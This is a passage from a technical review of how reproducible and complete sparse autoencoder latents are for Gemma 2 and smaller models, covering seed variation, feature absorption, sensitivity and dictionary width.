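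All of this noise comes from re-evaluating one dictionary, and retraining it adds more. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12, each from three seeds, and scored them at intervals on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished the four designs despite variation from seed and training time, and four of those seven measure basic properties such as reconstruction error. The training seed accounted for 71 percent of the variance in the accuracy of the best single latent on five datasets, while the design accounted for 5 percent. These percentages are rough because the sample included only four similar designs and three seeds.

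Gemma Scope has no second training run, so we can't tell how much of a difference between its 16k and 65k dictionaries comes from the random seed. The amount could be large for individual latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30 percent of the latents in a dictionary for Meta's Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds.

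## Do the same features return when a dictionary is trained again?

The 30 percent figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a design that isolates the effect of the random seed. Paulo and Belrose developed it on Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They then paired the latents one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. On Pythia, 42 percent of latents were shared. The pairs' similarities formed two clusters, one of near-copies and one of more or less unrelated pairs, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff.

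Comparing more runs turned up more counterparts, but with nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them still had none in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents looked interpretable. One was labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the latent fired. Yet the latent paired with it in the other run fired on fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a latent would reappear if the dictionary were trained again.

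Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in those with more latents active at once, and more overlap after longer training. The Llama dictionary had 131k latents, so its low overlap is probably partly due to its width. It also read from an MLP, whereas most findings about Gemma 2 come from the residual stream, so the Llama figure can't simply be applied to them.

### Measurements on Gemma 2

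Two groups have retrained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. Song and colleagues trained seven types of dictionary on the layer 12 residual stream, using two seeds for each type. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. They measured agreement between runs with the PW-MCC, which is the average cosine similarity between latents matched one-to-one across two runs. The table also gives their results for layer 8 of Pythia 160M, where the dictionaries had 16,384 latents.

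| Dictionary type | Gemma 2 2B | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| BatchTopK | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Gated | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| P-Anneal | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Standard (ReLU with an L1 penalty) | 0.57 | 0.47 |

These scores are somewhat inflated because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The score of 0.79 is an average cosine similarity, not the share of latents that returned. It would correspond to about 75 percent returning if those latents averaged 0.95 and the rest averaged 0.3, but other mixtures give the same score.

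On Pythia, the rarest TopK latents had an average similarity of 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96. A language model also rated how alike the labels of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7, so latents with similar directions tended to have similar meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured individual latents instead. They trained their own TopK dictionaries from many seeds and computed each latent's reappearance rate at the 0.7 threshold. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. Here are their results for Gemma 2 2B:

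| Layer | Group | 16k | 32k | 65k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Stable | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% |
| | Unstable | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 12 | Stable | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| | Unstable | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 18 | Stable | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% |
| | Unstable | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

This is much more encouraging than 30 percent. Very few latents appear in only one run, and about half or more return almost every time. But at layer 12 with a 16k dictionary, 42 percent of latents, or about 6,900, return in some runs and not in others.

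The two sets of results are compatible. At layer 12 and width 65k, the percentages in the table imply that between 48 and 95 percent of latents would have a match in any one additional run, depending on how often latents in the middle group recur, and the TopK score of 0.79 falls within that range.

Gerasimov and colleagues don't state how many runs they used for the Gemma rows, which affects what "stable" means there. With 20 or more comparisons, a latent can be absent from one and still count as stable. With five, it has to appear in all of them, and a latent with a true reappearance rate of 0.9 would do that only 59 percent of the time. Their GPT-2 results also vary a little. For what looks like the same layer 7 setting, one table lists 52 percent of latents as stable and another lists 45 percent. I would treat the Gemma percentages as accurate to within several points.

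None of these dictionaries is part of Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU and was trained on different text and many more tokens. Song and colleagues' JumpReLU score of 0.74 is the closest we have to an estimate for Gemma Scope, whose true figure is probably higher because it was trained for longer. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so two with the same layer, site and width but different L0 probably began with the same directions. Finding a latent in both is therefore weaker evidence of stability than finding it again after training from a new seed.

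### Are L1 or TopK dictionaries more reproducible?

A standard SAE uses an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the activations, while a TopK SAE simply keeps the $k$ largest. Song and colleagues found TopK far more consistent on both models. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose comparison at layer 7 and 16k includes the numbers needed to look into it:

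| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Sparsity doesn't explain the L1 advantage. With about 62 to 64 latents active, the L1 dictionary has 29 points more stable latents than TopK.

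Reconstruction quality explains part of the L1 dictionary's advantage in stability. Within each of these two types, dictionaries that reconstruct better have fewer stable latents, and the L1 dictionary reconstructs worse at equal sparsity. When the two dictionaries compared have nearly equal explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), the gap shrinks by roughly half, to about 14 points, although the L1 dictionary then uses almost three times as many active latents.

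Training length seems to point the wrong way. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a long-trained reference at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 type was ahead of BatchTopK at every amount, by a margin that shrank as the data grew. Song and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than either of the groups that favor L1, so short training should have helped L1 in their comparison, not hurt it. (This evidence is weak, because some of the L1 dictionaries had around 900 to 1,300 latents active, against 80 or 160 for BatchTopK.)

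That leaves the metric, and in particular how it treats dead latents. A latent that never fires gets little or no training, so it stays near its random starting direction and matches nothing in another run. Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, and on Pythia their standard SAE had many dead latents, while TopK had few. If the live latents of the standard dictionary on Gemma had an average similarity of 0.80, about the same as TopK, and the dead ones 0.08, about chance, then a dictionary with one third of its latents dead would score about 0.57, which is the score they report. They don't give the number of dead latents on Gemma, so this is only a guess. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive dead latents, and their L1 dictionaries had almost no unstable latents.

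One could check this by rescoring only the live latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a filter that would work here, which counts a latent as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1.

Experiments on artificial data disagree in the same way. With 16 true features in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues recovered the features with a score of 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the standard type. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used 768 dimensions. Both types scored 0.98 at about 3,000 features, but at about 9,000 the standard type fell to 0.78 and TopK to 0.23. So the ranking depends on the size of the problem and the training recipe, and neither type is more reproducible in general. I think the L1 advantage on GPT-2 is real, that a good part of it comes from accepting a worse reconstruction,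 and that nobody has settled which type is more reproducible on Gemma 2.

### How a latent can vanish while its content stays

If one run describes a 100-dimensional region of the residual stream with 100 perpendicular latents, rotating those latents at random within the region gives a new set that spans the same subspace and can rebuild any vector in it. But the best match for a typical old latent now has a cosine of only about 0.25, so every old latent counts as lost under the usual rule.

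Sparsity normally prevents such a rotation. If the model's features fire only a few at a time, a rotated dictionary needs many latents to express one feature, and training penalizes that. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ dictionary directions, every set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly independent, and the data contain enough different combinations. Then any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reconstruct the data perfectly are the same, up to the order and scale of their latents.

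Real dictionaries don't reconstruct perfectly, and the condition on linear dependence can also fail. Gerasimov and colleagues deliberately violated it in their artificial data by placing 20 of the 100 features in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the guarantee is lost once $k$ reaches 2, and their data had 8 features active at a time. Those 20 features were the ones that failed to return reliably.

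Rotation inside the plane can't fully explain that case, however. At a threshold of 0.7, four latents evenly spaced in the plane would match every direction in it. Since the features in the plane returned only a quarter of the time, either other runs left part of the plane uncovered or many of the learned latents pointed partly out of it.

The true features were still recoverable, at least in part. Take an activation where exactly one unstable latent is active, and suppose the dictionary has got everything else right. The reconstruction error is then the true feature minus its stand-in. Adding the stand-in back gives

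$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{g}} \approx \mathbf{g}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ is the unstable latent's contribution and $\mathbf{g}$ the feature it stands in for. Gerasimov and colleagues collected many such vectors, grouped them into clusters and used the cluster centers as new decoder directions, which were much closer to the true features. They present this as a diagnostic, not a training method, since it requires knowing how many features to look for. When they fixed the new directions in place and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction didn't improve.

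Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a real model by training 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. They measured the effective rank of each group of latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which their directions spread. For equal numbers of latents, it was about 450 to 500 for the unstable group and 620 for the stable one. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run worked nearly as well on another.

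So unstable latents tend to occupy a particular part of the space, though "low-rank" is relative here. A subspace of 450 dimensions out of 768 would capture, on average, 59 percent of a random direction's squared length, so some of the overlap between runs is expected by chance. A region with hundreds of dimensions is also very different from a plane with 20 features in it. The GPT-2 results are what one would expect if shared subspaces make latents unstable in practice, but they don't show that a given lost latent has been replaced by a different basis for the same content.

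### How much do unstable latents matter?

On GPT-2, unstable latents apparently don't matter very much. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of the model. They removed four times as many unstable latents because these fire less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, against 0.44 percent for stable ones). Even so, removing the stable latents reduced explained variance and worsened next-token prediction far more.

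Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. Labels for unstable latents mostly described spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or "wr". The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of these labels, compared with 11 percent of labels for stable latents. Stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88 percent accuracy on 100 test cases, using only their labels.

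To test whether the method itself makes some directions return regardless of the data, the same team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Far fewer latents were stable, and most were unstable, across a wide range of matching thresholds. The stability in the ordinary model therefore reflects something the model learned. Label quality was not a reliable sign of learning, because the labels of many latents from the random model also scored highly.

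All of this work, including the experiments on subspaces and the random model, used GPT-2 or artificial data. For Gemma 2, Gerasimov and colleagues report only the shares of stable and unstable latents. The GPT-2 experiments mostly compare these two extremes, but at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B only about 210 of 16,384 latents are unstable, while thousands are in the middle group. It is still an open question whether a latent that returns in half of all runs behaves more like a stable or an unstable one, and for Gemma 2 this matters more than how the extremes differ.

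### The odds for a finding that uses three latents

Suppose a paper's argument depends on three latents at layer 12 of the 2B model, from a 16k TopK dictionary like those of Gerasimov and colleagues. If they were a random draw, the probability that all three are in the stable group would be

$$0.563^3 \approx 0.18$$

The chance that at least one of the three is in the unstable group is much smaller, $1 - 0.987^3$, or about 4 percent. By far the most likely case is that at least one comes from the middle group, so the exact set would appear in some retrained dictionaries but not others.

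Researchers pick latents with a strong effect rather than drawing them at random. On GPT-2, stable latents contributed more to reconstruction and prediction, fired more often and were more likely to reach very high activations. Ranking latents by a difference in mean activation, or by their effect on the output, should therefore favor stable ones. If stable latents were twice as likely as the others to be selected, each selected latent would have a 72 percent chance of being stable, and all three would be stable 37 percent of the time.

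That factor of two is made up. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random members of each group and didn't measure how often latents chosen for a strong effect reappear. Selection could also favor less stable latents, since a search for a narrow concept or a spelling pattern will tend to find rare latents of the less stable kind.

A researcher could test her own latents by retraining the dictionary, but she would need many runs to show that a latent is highly stable. If it reappears in all of five new runs, she can say with 95 percent confidence only that its reappearance rate is above 0.55. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 0.95, she would need 59 runs without a miss. But five runs are enough to show that a latent is not stable if it is missing from three of them.

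### Does more training data help?

It does, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues kept 1, 5 or 10 percent of the activations from a stream meant for 500 million tokens and compared the resulting dictionaries with one trained on the whole stream. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict test, in which encoder and decoder both have to match. These are the shares of latents that passed at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

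| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

After 25 or 50 million training tokens, reconstruction was already about as good as after 500 million, but at 50 million, 71 percent of the BatchTopK latents still did not match the reference. An SAE can therefore stop improving on the usual measures long before its latents settle, which was the worry about the SAEBench training curves. Many latents had a recognizable counterpart even at 5 million tokens. Pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67 percent of BatchTopK latents at that point, though the average decoder cosine was only 0.45.

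These figures don't measure how often features reappear on retraining, because the dictionaries were trained on different amounts of data. The runs also probably began from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would be extremely unlikely with independent starting points. If the runs did share starting weights, dictionaries trained from different seeds would agree less than these do.

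Beyond 500 million tokens, the evidence on training length comes from smaller models. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases the overlap on Pythia 160M. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then leveled off at about 8 percent, while the stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly. This is encouraging for Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, but even very long training doesn't make every latent reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues give a theoretical reason, which is that more data makes two runs converge only if the training objective has a single best dictionary and training finds it.

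### Training methods for consistent dictionaries

The most direct remedy is to train several dictionaries and keep the latents that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many GPT-2 runs, removed near-duplicates, chose the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly better than a standard dictionary on two SAEBench measures and slightly worse on two others. Some latents became less reproducible again during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. The drawback is the compute needed for the extra runs, though a modest number of them was enough.

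A second approach changes the SAE so that fewer dictionaries fit the data equally well. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) allow negative activations, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They then add a penalty that pushes the directions of latents that are active together towards right angles. On Pythia 160M, the average decoder cosine between runs was 0.81 for TopK, 0.87 with negative activations alone and 0.86 with both changes. A more powerful encoder made results on artificial data almost perfectly consistent, but on Pythia it lowered the average to 0.80.

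More importantly, they matched the latents of two runs and measured how much the sets of active latents overlapped on the same input. For TopK, the overlap was only 40 percent of the combined set, despite the average cosine of 0.81. With negative activations, it rose to 63 percent. The Gemma 2 measurements above compare only decoder directions, so they can't detect such differences. They probably overstate the stability of claims like "this latent detects medical text".

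Choi and colleagues drop the encoder. For each activation, they search for the sparse combination of latents that reconstructs it best, then update the dictionary and repeat. Across GPT-2, Pythia 160M and two image models, average decoder similarity between runs was 0.84, which is 18 percent above the average of six existing methods but only 2 percent above the best of them. The consistency of activations improved more, by 13 percent over the best existing method. The method takes more computation, and they haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

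Their experiments also show that a consistency score can mislead. On Pythia, removing the penalty on similar latents raised decoder similarity from 0.81 to 0.84, but it also produced about 3,200 duplicate latents, while the full method produced none.

Only one of these remedies has a result on Gemma 2. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend Matryoshka SAEs by putting all latents in a strict order, which leaves fewer ways to arrange the same content. They report better consistency than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and on a small Pythia model. Ordinary Matryoshka SAEs are a weak baseline, however, since they scored 0.58 on Gemma 2 2B in Song and colleagues' comparison, while plain TopK scored 0.79.

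## What changes when the dictionary is wider or less sparse?

Changing a dictionary's width or L0 has more predictable effects than retraining it from a new seed, which changes some of its latents more or less at random. In a wider dictionary, latents tend to be more specific, and the general ones that remain tend to miss more of the cases they should cover. Lowering L0 tends to have the same effects. The sparsity penalty causes these changes.

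### Two ways to encode the same content

Suppose Gemma 2 represents medicine with a direction $\mathbf{m}$ and surgery with a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{s}$, both of length 1. Text about surgery is always about medicine too. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, 80 are medical but not surgical, with activation $\mathbf{m}$, and 20 are surgical, with activation $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{s}$. (The example ignores everything else in the residual stream.) A dictionary with two latents to spare can encode this in two ways:

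| Encoding | Medicine latent | Surgery latent | Total firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | fires on 100 tokens, adds $\mathbf{m}$ | fires on 20 tokens, adds $\mathbf{s}$ | 120 |
| Absorbed | fires on 80 tokens, adds $\mathbf{m}$ | fires on 20 tokens, adds $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{s}$ | 100 |

Both encodings reconstruct every activation perfectly, but Gemma Scope's loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. Over the sample, the penalty totals $120\lambda$ for the separate encoding and $100\lambda$ for the absorbed one. Training therefore favors the absorbed encoding, in which the "medicine" latent never fires on surgery.

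The gap comes from the encoder. With the encoder direction $\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{s}$, the medicine latent has a value of 1 on ordinary medical text and $1 - 1 = 0$ on surgical text. Its decoder direction is still $\mathbf{m}$, so comparing only decoder directions would not reveal the gap.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved a more gradual version of the result. Let the medicine latent's encoder be $\mathbf{m} - \delta\mathbf{s}$ and the surgery latent's decoder $\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{m}$, with $\delta$ anywhere from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed). The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and an L1 penalty comes to

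$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{medicine only}}$$

per token. In the example this falls steadily from 0.12 to 0.10 as $\delta$ rises. Under Gemma Scope's penalty, which counts active latents, the saving comes only once the medicine latent is completely silent on surgery.

If the dictionary also has room for latents for drugs, diagnosis and every other branch of medicine, each of them can likewise fire in place of the general medicine latent, so that fewer latents are active. Eventually the general latent has no tokens left, and the result is ordinary feature splitting. Splitting is the milder problem, because a researcher can usually recognize the pieces and use them together. With absorption, the general latent remains and looks complete, even though it doesn't fire on some medical tokens.

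Real activations are less regular than this, and absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data and let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at about a fifth of its usual strength. The absorbing latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so the general latent has to correct the difference. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general latent's activation on inputs with both features was 0.67 instead of 1. The effect also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty but limits the number of active latents, so absorption frees a place for another latent.

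### Gaps in the first-letter latents

Counting such gaps in a real model requires a concept for which the right answer is never in doubt. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete, which the model does well. They then trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation, on the activations at the new word. For each probe, they picked the latent with the closest encoder direction in every 16k and 65k Gemma Scope residual stream dictionary for this model.

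No dictionary matched the probes on F1 score, which combines precision (how often a latent is right when it fires) with recall (how many of the right cases it fires on). The letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as z had their highest F1 in the sparsest dictionaries.

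In the 16k dictionary at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Instead, latent 1085 fires, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. The cosine between latent 1085's decoder direction and the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does when it fires. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the claim that latent 6510 detects words starting with S fails for "short", but the model still represents the word's first letter along the expected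 direction and uses it.

To measure how often such cases occur, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for that letter. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed. It was higher at 65k than at 16k and rose as L0 fell, with no clear pattern by layer. Every dictionary they tested had some absorption, including their own SAEs for two other small models, so choosing a better width or L0 can reduce the problem but probably not remove it. The affected letters varied widely between dictionaries, so a recheck in a second dictionary may well find different gaps.

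These rates are probably too low, because they leave out words on which the letter latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the absorbed direction. They also stop at layer 17, because by about layer 18 attention has moved the spelling information to the position where the model answers, so zeroing a latent at the word no longer has an effect. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the causal test with a measure of how much of the probe direction each latent contributes. Their version works at every layer and counts partial absorption, but it can't show that the model uses the absorbed information.

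Splitting was also easy to find. In a 16k dictionary at layer 0, one latent responds to lowercase "l" and another to uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues detected such pairs by training a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. Splits were more common in dictionaries with lower L0.

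The sample texts on a latent's Neuronpedia page are all texts on which it fires, so for a claim such as "this latent detects medical text", they are evidence of precision but not of recall. Testing recall requires medical texts collected without using the latent. Even when the latent doesn't fire, the model may still be representing medicine through another latent.

Absorption also weakens some interventions more than others. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual value. This worked better with 16k dictionaries than with 65k ones, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. Even with the best dictionaries, the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain this, because switching off a latent does nothing on a word where it was already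 inactive. Ordinary steering, which adds a latent's decoder direction, should be less affected, because absorption leaves the general latent's decoder intact.

### Do other latents have gaps as well?

Spelling could be an extreme case, because thousands of words fall under each letter and any of them could have its own latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured gaps without choosing a concept in advance. For each latent, they collected 15 texts on which it fires and had GPT-4.1-mini write about ten new texts of the same kind, without showing it any label for the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

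Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity in 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of the 2B model, with widths from 65k to 1M and L0 from about 20 to 200. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at 65k and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1M. At a fixed width, sensitivity was higher in dictionaries with a higher L0. Both trends remained after they reweighted the latents to give every dictionary the same distribution of firing rates, a control for the fact that latents in wide dictionaries fire less often.

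A typical latent is therefore much more reliable than the case of "short" might suggest, even at 1M, but the exceptions are hard to spot. In the 1M dictionary with an L0 of 107, 1,347 of the examined latents had labels that predicted their firing with a score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

To check whether the generated texts were close enough to the originals, human annotators compared them with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated texts on which the latent failed to fire as indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83 percent of those on which it did fire. This is good evidence that the generated texts were close enough, although the sample included only 62 texts on which the latent failed. Some failures do seem to come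 from the method. Of eight well-labeled latents with a sensitivity of zero, three may have failed because the generated passages began with the words that should have triggered them, with no context before them.

Tian and colleagues dropped latents that fired too rarely to yield 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the example was cut to a short passage. These filters removed 51 percent of latents at 65k and 79 percent at 1M, so the averages describe fairly common latents that need little context. Because the filters removed a larger share at 1M, the reported gap between the widths is more likely too small than too large. Latents for narrow concepts, which safety researchers often look for, may be missing from the sample.

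Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE types from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent absorption. In SAEBench, their absorption score hardly worsens with width, so absorption probably isn't the only reason that latents in wide dictionaries fail to activate on some relevant inputs.

### Which benchmark scores improve with width?

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on Gemma Scope dictionaries with widths from 16k to 1M, at three layers in each of the 2B and 9B models. The table shows the trends with width. The last column comes from their own dictionaries for the 2B model, which differ only in L0.

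| Score | What it measures | Wider dictionary | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text from the reconstruction | Better | Better |
| Autointerp | How well labels predict firing | Better | Often worse |
| Absorption | How much of a first-letter direction the wrong latents carry | Worse | Better |
| SCR | Removing a spurious cue | Worse | Best at moderate L0 |
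| TPP | Disabling one class only | Worse | Better |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of the best single latent | Little consistent change | Best at moderate L0 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous biology knowledge only | Depends mostly on layer | – |

A wider dictionary reconstructs more and has latents that are easier to label, but it is worse at capturing a whole concept in a few latents. The better labels are consistent with the lower sensitivity, because a label for a very specific latent can predict its firing well on a sample of texts even if the latent misses many cases of the same kind.

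The SCR and TPP results need some caution because both scores can get worse with longer training, and Gemma Scope's 1M dictionaries trained for longer than the 16k ones. That could explain some of the decline but not all of it, because Karvonen and colleagues trained their own dictionaries equally long at every width, and SCR still fell from 4k to 65k for most dictionary types. The decline also persisted when they removed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, so splitting and absorption are more likely causes than the fact that SCR removes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wide dictionary.

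The layer sometimes mattered more than the width. At layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, unlearning scores were near zero at every dictionary width.

### What a narrow dictionary leaves out

Gaps grow with width, but working only at 16k has a drawback too, because a narrower dictionary lacks some concepts altogether. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents from one dictionary into another, a method they call stitching. They used two Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of the 2B model, with widths of 16k and 32k and nearly equal L0 (43.4 and 41.5). They inserted each 32k latent into the 16k dictionary and measured whether the reconstruction error fell or rose.

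It can rise because the narrow dictionary may already supply the same content. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be its reconstruction error on some token and $\mathbf{v}$ what the inserted latent adds. The new squared error is

$$\|\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{v}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v} + \|\mathbf{v}\|^2$$

which is lower than before only if $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v} > \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$. In other words, more than half of what the latent adds must have been missing.

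A 32k latent's highest decoder cosine with any 16k latent predicted fairly well whether adding it to the 16k dictionary would reduce the reconstruction error. Latents below about 0.4 tended to reduce the error, so Leask and colleagues call them novel. Latents above 0.4 tended to increase it, which means they were largely redundant, but they can still replace their 16k counterparts. Leask and colleagues turned the 16k dictionary into the 32k one step by step, by adding the novel latents and then swapping in the others in related groups.

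The threshold of 0.4 is far below the usual 0.7. A latent can be redundant without having a close match, because several latents in the narrow dictionary may together represent its content. For example, an equal mixture of four perpendicular latents has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them. The 0.7 rule would count it as missing from the narrow dictionary, even though the dictionary can reproduce its direction exactly. So if the best match for a 32k latent at 16k has a cosine of 0.5, the 16k dictionary lacks that latent but can probably still represent its direction. The threshold describes only a tendency, and it may not carry over to other sites or widths. For the GPT-2 dictionaries in the same study, the dividing line was 0.7.

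In GPT-2, too, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in a 768-latent dictionary, where the nearest latents had cosines of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction was noticeably worse on text where the "make sure" latent fires, and the same was true on average for the other latents without a counterpart. But even when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, about 6 percent of latents had no counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. Gemma Scope has no such baseline, so we don't know how many of its latents are novel because of the extra width.

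### Is there a right width?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit is a combination of others), and argue that no dictionary width gives such a set. The novel latents in larger dictionaries show that the smaller ones are incomplete. The argument against atomicity is that training for sparsity rewards firing fewer latents, which also causes absorption, and a wider dictionary can do this by combining features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each color and shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination of color and shape, so that only one fires.

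To test whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rewrote each latent as a sum of parts, using about four per latent. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. Many of the parts resembled latents from a small dictionary trained directly on the model.

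This shows that large dictionaries contain compound latents. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 really uses the parts, since one can write any direction as a sum of others, and the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues ran this decomposition only on GPT-2 and say they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, so when two widths disagree about a latent, neither is automatically right. For Gemma 2, the stitching results support the narrower conclusion that the 16k dictionary is incomplete.

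### How a narrow dictionary blends features

A narrow dictionary also distorts the latents it contains. If the medicine example has room for only one latent, the best one points partly towards surgery. A latent that points exactly at $\mathbf{m}$ leaves a squared error of 1 on each of the 20 surgical tokens, for a total of 20. Tilting it by 13 degrees towards $\mathbf{s}$ reduces the total to about 15.3. The latent still fires on the same 100 tokens, so the tilt doesn't increase the sparsity penalty.

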